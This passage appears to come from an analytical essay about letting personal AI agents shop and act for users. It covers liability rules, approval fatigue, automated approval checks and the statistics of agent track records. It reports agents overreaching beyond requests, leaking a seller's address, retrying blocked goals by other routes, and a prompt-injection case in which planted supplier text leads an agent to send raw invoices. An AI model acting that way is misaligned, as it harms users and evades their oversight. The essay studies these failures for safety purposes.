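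Customers who pay with Link, the Stripe wallet that Muse can use, get less help from Stripe. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service*, Stripe generally won't intervene in a dispute with a seller, though it may take on more responsibility for digital goods marked "Sold through Link". Users are responsible for what anyone does with their login details until they report a problem. Customers who pay by card through Link still keep whatever rights the card gives them.

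Retailers have started to protect themselves too. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) treat purchases by an agent that the customer has authorised as transactions authorised by the customer, who is responsible for reviewing what the agent does and reporting anything outside its permissions. Target says it will judge disputes by the permissions in force at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the law. The clause may be less harsh in practice than it sounds. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* reports that, according to a Target spokesperson, purchases made through Google's Gemini remain returnable under the standard policy.

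Best Buy added a "Digital Agent" section to its terms in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies. The terms also forbid customers from using "intelligent agents" to navigate or search its sites. A customer whose agent shops there without the retailer's permission could therefore breach the terms even if the agent makes no mistake. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an agent may violate terms that neither it nor its developer has read.

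British regulators are stricter about agents that belong to the shop. Downes reports that the Competition and Markets Authority holds a retailer responsible if its AI agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. This wouldn't help a shopper whose own agent had misunderstood what she wanted.

### One suitcase under each set of rules

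Suppose Carla, who lives in Ohio, asks her agent to buy a black cabin-size suitcase for up to $150, then boards a flight. The agent orders a navy one for $140 that is too big for the cabin. No one has hacked the agent, and the shop sends what the agent ordered.

| Rules | Likely outcome for Carla |
|---|---|
| Target's terms, if she bought it there | She can return it under the usual policy. If it is too late for that, the order probably counts as hers |
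| US credit card law | Probably no refund, since the agent had authority to use the card and the suitcase arrived as ordered |
| Visa's dispute questions | Unclear, because Carla meant to buy a suitcase and the shop handled the sale correctly |
| American Express's promised cover | $140 and reasonable extra charges, if the agent is registered, her authenticated instruction included the colour and size, and she tried to return it |
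| Stripe's terms, if she paid with Link | Stripe stays out of it, and she has to go to the shop or her card company |
| AP2, with colour and size in her signed limits | The shop's software should reject the basket before she pays |
| AP2, with only a price limit | The order goes through, and the record shows that it was within her limits |

For an ordinary purchase, being able to return the item helps Carla more than most of the legal protection does. If the shop had sold the suitcase as final sale, only the American Express cover would clearly pay her back, and only if she had used an eligible card and agent.

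If Carla had instead asked for "a really nice suitcase", American Express could refuse her claim because nobody can verify whether the navy one qualifies. She would be in a stronger position if she were defrauded. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder, told CBS News that a phishing site could trick an agent into entering a card number. If a thief then used the number, the charges would be unauthorised in the ordinary sense, and the $50 limit should apply.

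Approving the purchase could have left Carla worse off. If the agent had shown her the basket and she had signed without noticing the colour, AP2 would have preserved her signature as evidence that she had agreed to a navy suitcase. The earlier version of the protocol includes a similar case, with blue shoes instead of red. That version lists cases as a guide to how liability could fall, but it gives only the evidence for each, and the card networks decide who pays. Dispute handling is outside the current version's scope.

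None of the rules in the table require the agent's maker to pay. This is a serious problem for the case for broad delegation, which depends on losses falling on someone who can prevent them from happening again. Neither Carla nor Target can fix the agent. American Express has some leverage, since it could presumably refuse to register an agent that keeps costing it money. But Meta, the company best placed to prevent the error, tells Muse's users that they are responsible if a purchase goes wrong, so for now it mainly risks its reputation.

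One person interviewed in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) described liability as "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it between themselves. Another, Maher, doubted that terms and conditions would protect retailers from "perceptual liability", giving the example of an agent that buys an unwanted blazer from the Gap. Customers may well blame the shop whatever they agreed to, and the shop may refund them to keep their business. That gives a regular customer some protection when an agent buys a $60 blazer, but it is a poor reason to let an agent book a $3,000 holiday.

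### Harm that a refund can't repair

A refund would have done nothing for Matt Robb after Muse gave his home address to a buyer he didn't know, because a disclosure can't be undone the way a hotel bill can be repaid.

A cancelled medical appointment is harder still to compensate. Suppose an agent tidying a calendar cancels a scan because it clashes with a work meeting, and the next free slot is ten weeks away. Cancelling was free, so there is no charge to dispute. If the patient turns out to have cancer, she would have to show that the delay made a difference to claim damages, which may be impossible even if it did.

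Agents can also harm people other than their users. An agent might reserve tables at four restaurants while its user decides where to eat, then cancel three of the reservations an hour before dinner. Those restaurants have no contract with the agent's maker and no card payment to dispute. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) warns that agents can build profiles of a shopper's friends and family from what she tells them while choosing presents. The people profiled haven't agreed to this and may never find out.

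Supporters of broad delegation can reply that the law already provides compensation for irreparable harm. A driver who breaks someone's spine has to pay even though money can't repair it, and the prospect of paying makes drivers and their insurers more careful. The usual proposal for AI is strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm its agent causes even if the company took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed this along with compulsory insurance for AI developers in a 2024 paper. He was writing about catastrophic risks, but the reasoning also applies to a cancelled scan, since the patient can't inspect the software to prove that its maker was careless.

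Insurance would make sure there was money to pay claims, which matters because many agents come from tiny startups. The medical agent in Utah's prescription trial, for example, is already covered by a malpractice policy. Insurers could also charge more for agents that cause more harm, as they do with drivers. But they normally rely on claims arriving separately, and one bad update could make a million agents cancel appointments in the same week. In a correlated failure like this, many copies of one system make the same error at about the same time. An insurer might limit this risk by capping what it pays for any single event, which would leave later claimants with little.

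Supporters can defend caps because a company can't easily insure against an unlimited bill. Workers' compensation in the United States, for example, pays injured workers according to a set scale, usually through insurance, and doesn't require them to prove that their employer was at fault. In return, they generally can't sue the employer for more. A similar scheme for agents could pay Robb a fixed sum for a leaked address without making him prove his losses. But someone would have to choose the sum, and if it were too low, companies might treat it as a routine expense.

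A 2024 EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so it might help the patient if she could prove that a defect caused her harm. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves, which rules out claims over Carla's suitcase and probably Robb's address.

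Even a generous scheme would pay the patient only after she became ill. The comparison that favours refunds over checks for washing powder favours checking here. If she would give up 1,000 hours to avoid losing the scan, a one-minute check that reliably catches the mistake is worthwhile even if the agent wrongly cancels only one appointment in 50,000.

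## Whether asking the user prevents harm

A one-minute check would save the patient's scan only if she read the request before tapping "approve". Supporters of per-action approval and supporters of refunds disagree partly about how often people read requests before approving them. If people rarely do, the safety argument for approval fails, but the consent argument still holds, because a person can want the final say over a sofa without being good at spotting errors.

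### What a question costs and what it saves

The rule for comparing checks with returns also works in money. Asking pays when

error rate × chance the user catches the error × loss avoided > cost of asking

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its $40 purchases wrong, and each uncaught error wastes the full $40. If the user catches half of the errors when the agent asks her, asking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $40, or $0.40 per purchase. If she takes 30 seconds to check and values her time at $20 an hour, each check costs her about $0.17, so the agent should ask.

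Suppose the agent reorders $10 of coffee and gets the order wrong 0.5% of the time. When asked to approve the order, the user catches only a fifth of the errors, because she has seen the same order every fortnight for a year. Asking saves her an average of 0.005 × 0.2 × $10, or $0.01, and takes the same $0.17 of her time.

These numbers are invented, and the result in the first case depends heavily on the assumed $40 loss. If she can return the wrong item with 20 minutes' effort, the error costs her about $6.67, and asking saves only 7 cents. For ordinary returnable purchases, the supporters of refunds seem to be right. But with a bill like Heyneman's $31,000, a 30-second check would pay for itself even if he caught only one such error in 20, as long as the agent made that kind of mistake more than about once in 9,000 tries.

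The chance of catching an error also depends on how often the agent asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code, its programming agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

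Those rates would change the answer for the $40 purchase:

| Share of errors the user catches | Saved per purchase | Left after $0.17 of her time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.40 | $0.23 |
| 21% | $0.17 | About nothing |
| 17% | $0.14 | −$0.03 |
| 5% | $0.04 | −$0.13 |

Someone who catches only 5% of errors probably isn't spending 30 seconds on each request. A two-second tap costs her about a cent of her time, so by this calculation she still gains three cents. But the agent's maker can't count the tap as much of a safeguard, because she misses 19 of every 20 errors.

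Anthropic ran this test to support a product that replaces such requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A shopper might check more carefully when spending her own money. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the stakes were the same throughout, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with.

### Approval fatigue

Researchers use the term approval fatigue for when people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are inattentive, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 97 of them. A comparison within the same product is more informative. Anthropic found that users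 reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. Plans presumably give people more to disagree with, but the higher rejection rate still shows that these users are willing to say no when the question seems worth reading.

Many users also find ways to stop the prompts. In the screening for a user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A personal agent could easily make the same mistake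 by asking "Reply to buyer?" without mentioning that the reply contains a home address.

A product that asks for approval of every action can protect its users less than one that asks about only a few, because users turn the questions off.

Fatigue is also a problem for graduated autonomy. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Weber and Taneja's seeded checks are meant to expose such approvals. Even when a user refuses an action, the agent often tries another route to the same goal.

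None of this is unique to AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) connects it to older research on permission screens and security warnings. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of people paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Only 3% of those surveyed online could answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

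But people don't ignore every warning. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published a study of more than 25 million warnings in web browsers. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. Users may heed malware warnings more partly because these are rarer and usually right, whereas certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites. The design of the warning probably also matters.

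### People supervising agents

Approval did better in the experiment closest to a personal agent than in the coding test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

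The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Based on the number of actions that got through, the rules seem to have stopped about 40% of the overreach and per-action approval about 60%.

People with standing rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which sent those decisions back to them. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved the overreaching actions more often than the other groups did. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan's result suggests that asking less often is not enough to make people careful. Perhaps some participants assumed that any request reaching them had already passed their own rules.

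An older experiment found almost no benefit from step-by-step approval. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, including paying off a credit card and booking flights. The agent got 54% of the tasks right when it planned and acted alone, and 53% when people checked each action and could correct it. Checking clearly helped with only one task, a trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The agent tended to choose an itinerary for that trip that didn't match the request, which users could see by comparing the two. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products, although the people checking agents have changed less.

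Errors are harder to notice when the agent's work looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology company to use an agent to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets for a family of four. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one. Three of those six users noticed, but none of them worked out the right total.

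The researchers then built a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 other people, it helped them find errors faster, but overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying because most designers would add a similar summary to an approval screen.

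A larger study also found overconfidence. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The instructions warned them that the automatic tests covered only basic functionality. The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and about six on the others. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

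Seeing the agent fail seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to estimate the size of the drop reliably, but if attention fades that fast, a user who catches a bad purchase on Monday may be no more careful by Wednesday than before.

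Supervising an agent can still protect people from some manipulation they would miss alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for the manipulation less often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They also found supervising more mentally demanding and noticed less of the page outside the agent's path.

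Whether asking the user prevents harm depends heavily on what the request shows. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

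With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact details, their original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24% when the same facts were arranged to show the consequence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoices. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further drop from rearranging it may be chance, since the interval for that difference includes zero.

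Better requests take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fourth design. For the $40 purchase, the ordinary prompt would save $0.36 and cost $0.09 of the user's time, while the fourth design would save $0.61 and cost $0.18, so the fourth design is better by about 15 cents. However, volunteers refused 14% of harmless requests with the fourth design, compared with 8% with the ordinary prompt, and the simple formula leaves out the cost of refusing a good purchase.

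The catch rates in these studies vary widely, and one likely reason is how common the errors were.

| Study | What people caught | How common the errors were |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14% of dangerous commands | One request per session |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% of hidden defects | A hidden defect in one task in three, and a visible failure in another third |
| Hossain and colleagues | 45% to 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the design | Half of all requests |
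| Yan | About 60% of overreaching actions, with per-action approval | 7 of 18 actions |

The tasks differ too much for a proper comparison. But it makes sense that people look harder when they keep finding mistakes, and a decent personal agent won't overreach seven times a day. As agents improve, their error rate and users' catch rate may well both fall. If the error rate on $40 purchases fell from 2% to 0.5% and the catch rate fell from 50% to 20%, asking would save an average of $0.04 per purchase instead of $0.40.

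### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models and shows how people supervise an agent outside experiments. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. It argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should care about whether people can monitor and intervene.

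These users are coding, where mistakes are unusually easy to correct because a programmer can test the agent's work before anyone relies on it and can usually restore the old version. A seller's agent, though, can send a message containing his address in a second, which is too fast for him to interrupt, and a user who is asleep can't interrupt the agent at all.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of good supervision than it first appears. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting, since Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agents run for longer. Still, the data show that many experienced users stop approving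 every step when they have the choice, so a law that made them continue would probably lead many of them to approve actions reflexively.

Users can oversee an agent in other ways besides approving or interrupting its actions. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards. A family could likewise cap the agent's grocery spending and check the receipts each month.

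### Letting software check the agent

Companies have begun to replace the user's approval with an automated check. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans, so the change now affects people who don't write code.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed.

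In the test with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people readily approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. Having people review every command as well would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, uses a similar check. The company reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

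There is less evidence for everyday tasks. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped roughly 54% of the overreach, slightly less than people did when approving each action. The reviewer was different from Anthropic's, and whether an action was overreach often depended on what the user had meant. Software can recognise a command that deletes a database more easily than it can tell whether Robb wanted to sell his keyboard for that price.

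Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's check as a big improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything, but arguably worse for someone who reads each request carefully. However, most people probably think they read each request carefully.

### Fewer questions at better moments

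Frequent requests are weak protection, but several of the same studies give reason to think that rare, well-chosen ones work. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests, and browser users mostly heed malware warnings.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when an agent should stop for a check during a long task. The model uses the chance that each step is correct and the time it takes to check the work, find an error and redo the steps after it. In the paper's shopping task, the agent got each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run is 0.875 to the eighth power, or about 34%. A user who checks only at the end will find something wrong about two times in three, and must then search all eight steps for the first mistake. Checking every step avoids the search but wastes time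 on steps that went well.

The model estimates the total time for each possible next checkpoint as

time to check + chance of an error × time to find the error and redo the work + expected time for the rest of the task

The method weights the middle term by where the first error is likely to be, then selects the checkpoint with the lowest total. Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting schedule with 48 people, who finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Of the participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The schedule reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

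This is good evidence that the timing of a question matters, but the experiment measured time rather than harm. The model assumes that the user can always correct a mistake and redo the work, which is possible with a shopping basket but not with a non-refundable flight. The researchers suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

Such checks might be few. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, and the share must be higher for an agent that sends messages and spends money. Even at 5%, a user whose agent took 100 actions a day would get five questions. An agent that also asked about reading web pages and comparing prices could easily ask 50.

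More precise permissions could reduce the number further. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that reuses an approval only within stated boundaries, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company. People granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts, and 15 of 16 preferred the new system.

None of these studies followed ordinary users for months while an agent asked them one important question a week. The results from Yan's participants suggest that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. The programmers' attention faded after one correct task, which suggests that even a rare question may get a careless answer. A maker who relies on a few questions should therefore test those too, by planting errors like the cat litter in Helen's basket.

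## How much a good record proves

Helen's agent may have passed its promotion test by luck. If its error rate had stayed at the 12.5% of its first fortnight, it would still have had about an 18% chance of making at most one mistake in 24 items. A family that relies on such a small sample will sometimes promote an agent that hasn't improved.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each time with probability p, and the result of one case has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is

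(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. The usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5%, so the highest failure rate that still fits a clean run is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an observer who has seen n cases without a failure can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, a run that long without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

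After 250 purchases without a failure, an agent's failure rate is probably below 3/250, or 1.2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 purchases without a failure. A household that makes 200 purchases a year would need 15 months to reach 250 and 15 years to reach 3,000. AWS scores an agent on 50 actions, and a clean record over that many shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%.

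Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations with neither can claim only that fewer than about 3% result in death or complications.

Most users won't decide in advance how many cases to count, but even if they stop at the worst moment, right before the first failure, the bound will be too low only about 5% of the time. Decision Science News also simulated runs that stopped halfway to the first failure, and the bounds from almost all of them were above the true failure rate.

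### After the first failure

One failure raises the bound by more than half. The highest rate that still fits the record is now the one at which an agent would fail once or not at all 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 4.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out the exact method for any number of failures, which gives these figures:

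| Failures so far | Upper bound after 250 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6,300 |

An agent that fails for the first time on its 3,000th purchase therefore needs roughly 1,700 more clean purchases to support the same claim, because the whole record counts, including the failure. If a maker instead resets the count after each failure and promotes the agent on its first clean run, almost any agent will eventually pass. An agent that gets 1 action in 20 wrong needs only about 240 actions, on average, to produce a clean run of 50.

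### The bound is not a best guess

A 95% bound is deliberately pessimistic. That suits a safety case, which has to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 purchase in 100 goes wrong", but it is the wrong number for deciding whether a question is worth the user's time.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no idea how reliable something is. After n successes in n trials, the expected chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 250 clean purchases, that is 0.4%, a third of the bound.

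The difference can change whether the agent should ask first. For the $40 purchase, a check took $0.17 of the user's time and caught half of the errors. The agent should ask if the error rate is 1.2%, because asking prevents an average loss of $0.24, but not if the rate is 0.4%, because asking then prevents an average loss of only $0.08.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later calculations. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends using all the information available. A user who knows that similar agents get 2% of purchases wrong should therefore give that figure some weight alongside her own 250 purchases.

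### Rare, large losses

After a clean run, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero. Cook points out in *First time seeing a rare event* that this estimate can be very accurate in absolute terms but infinitely wrong in relative terms. The difference between a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 hardly matters for milk, but for a $31,000 bill like Heyneman's, it changes the average loss per negotiation from $31 to $3.10.

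Suppose a user will accept an average loss of $1 each time her agent negotiates. A $31,000 mistake may then happen no more than once in 31,000 negotiations, and by the rule of three she would need 93,000 clean ones to show that. At one a day, this would take 255 years. If L is the possible loss and a is the average loss she will accept, the number of clean cases she needs is

n = 3L/a

A spending limit that reliably caps the loss at $100 reduces the number of cases needed from 93,000 to 300. A household can collect 300 cases, which is probably the best argument for combining a track record with a spending limit.

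Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Seeing the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

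Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only 50%. A year without a mistake therefore gives even odds of a second such year.

Fixing mistakes as they appear makes software more reliable, but progress slows. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and testers then have to wait a long time for the others. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

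Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception, which might help personal agents. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from over a million years to 16 days. An agent that buys things a few times a week also acts rarely, and its maker could run thousands of simulated purchases overnight.

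But somebody also has to decide whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the test. Checking that an agent stayed under $150 is much easier than checking that a particular customer would have liked the sofa. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after two decades and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

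A company can collect real cases much faster than a household can. If 93,000 users each let an agent conduct one negotiation, the company has enough cases in a day. But if the agent made Heyneman's mistake once in 1,000 negotiations, that day would produce 93 huge bills. It would be safer to collect the cases while users still approve each commitment, and to count the commitments they should have refused.

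### Visa's shopping test

AI models failed nearly 43% of the time on the Agentic Commerce Benchmark, a shopping test that Visa published on 5 November 2026. It is the most direct evidence of how reliably they shop. Each of the 22 models had three attempts at each of 15 tasks, such as buying a laptop, for a total of 990 runs.

In one task, a customer wants a new television. She mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier, but not her budget, the video formats she needs or that the television has to suit gaming. The model has to find these things out by talking to her. It passes only if it uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which may be to buy nothing. A model that guesses the right television without asking enough questions fails.

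The overall pass rate was 57.2%, but individual models ranged from 28.9% to 82.2%. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% on average, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. More expensive models also tended to do better, though the five most expensive still failed about a third of their runs. UDN's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* reports slightly different figures, such as an overall pass rate of 56.6%, but not different enough to affect the conclusions.

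Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, which is about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have been suitable, since a model could also fail by not discovering a requirement. But a shopper who got the right television that way was lucky and might not get the right one next time.

The benchmark tests only product choice, though Visa plans to add checkout and payment later. Visa sells payment services for AI agents, and the result does not help it sell them. In September, Forestell wrote that AI could already find products "quite well". menow.fr sensibly warns against treating the failure rate as the share of real purchases that go wrong. A customer who lists what she needs at the start should get better results.

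### What the three attempts show

The models passed all three attempts at a task in only 34.2% of cases. Visa rightly presents this as a problem with consistency, but the figure would be only about 19% if every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing (0.572 × 0.572 × 0.572 ≈ 0.19). If each model either always passed a task or always failed it, the figure would be 57.2%. The actual figure is about two fifths of the way from 19% to 57.2%, so successes cluster on particular tasks.

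Some of the clustering must come from differences between models, since the best ones pass far more often than the worst, but these differences can't easily explain all of it. Even if every model had either the best or the worst score, mixed to match the overall average, and did equally well on every task, all three attempts would pass only about 31% of the time. With a more realistic spread of scores, the figure would be nearer 23%. So each model is probably reliable at some tasks and unreliable at others.

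This favours granting authority separately for each kind of task. If a model has bought three suitable televisions, that is some evidence that it can buy televisions, but weaker evidence that it can buy laptops. Even for televisions, one success is not enough, because a model that had passed a task once passed both of the other attempts only about 60% of the time (34.2 / 57.2 ≈ 0.6).

Coding agents are similarly uneven. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models five times on each of its programming tasks. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned no credit on any run. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. A user who cares about one job would not see these differences in an overall ranking.

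Models also remain inconsistent on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change details like the wording or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

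The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. A maker who reports only single-try accuracy can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it is in use.

These figures probably overstate how often models get everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The exam also doesn't let models use tools or ask questions. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters for an agent that has to tell from a photograph whether a suitcase is black or navy.

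### New cases and easy tasks

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a test predicts reliability in use only if its cases match the mix that users will produce, and that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A seller whose agent has answered a hundred questions about key layout has learned almost nothing about how it will handle a request for her address. A model update or an attacker can also make the future unlike the past.

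Even repeated successes on familiar tasks may be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an agent has made 250 correct orders, all from the same 20 products. If it tends to get a given product either always right or always wrong, the record contains closer to 20 independent cases than 250. The record is then good evidence that the agent can order those 20 products correctly, but for similar new products it supports only the claim that the agent would get fewer than about 14% wrong. Helen's list of approved staples avoids this problem because it gives the agent no authority to order anything else.

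People also tend to give an agent easy tasks first. Meta advises new Muse users to do this, which is a sensible way to limit harm but produces a flattering record. Suppose an agent gets 0.2% of easy purchases wrong and 5% of hard ones. If its user starts with 240 easy purchases and 10 hard ones, there is a 37% chance that all 250 go well. If they do, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 1.2%. Suppose this encourages her to give the agent as many hard purchases as easy ones. Its failure rate then rises to 2.6%, more than twice the bound, although the agent hasn't changed.

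Counting the hard purchases separately would have shown her how little evidence she had about them. Ten purchases without a failure suggest only that the failure rate is below about 26%. The agent's maker could display that upper limit next to the button that gives the agent more authority.

### Errors nobody notices

A clean record may also mean that nobody looked carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions when a drug trial reports no harmful effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Agents' logs need the same questions. If users notice only a share d of the errors, the bound becomes

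p ≈ 3/(n × d)

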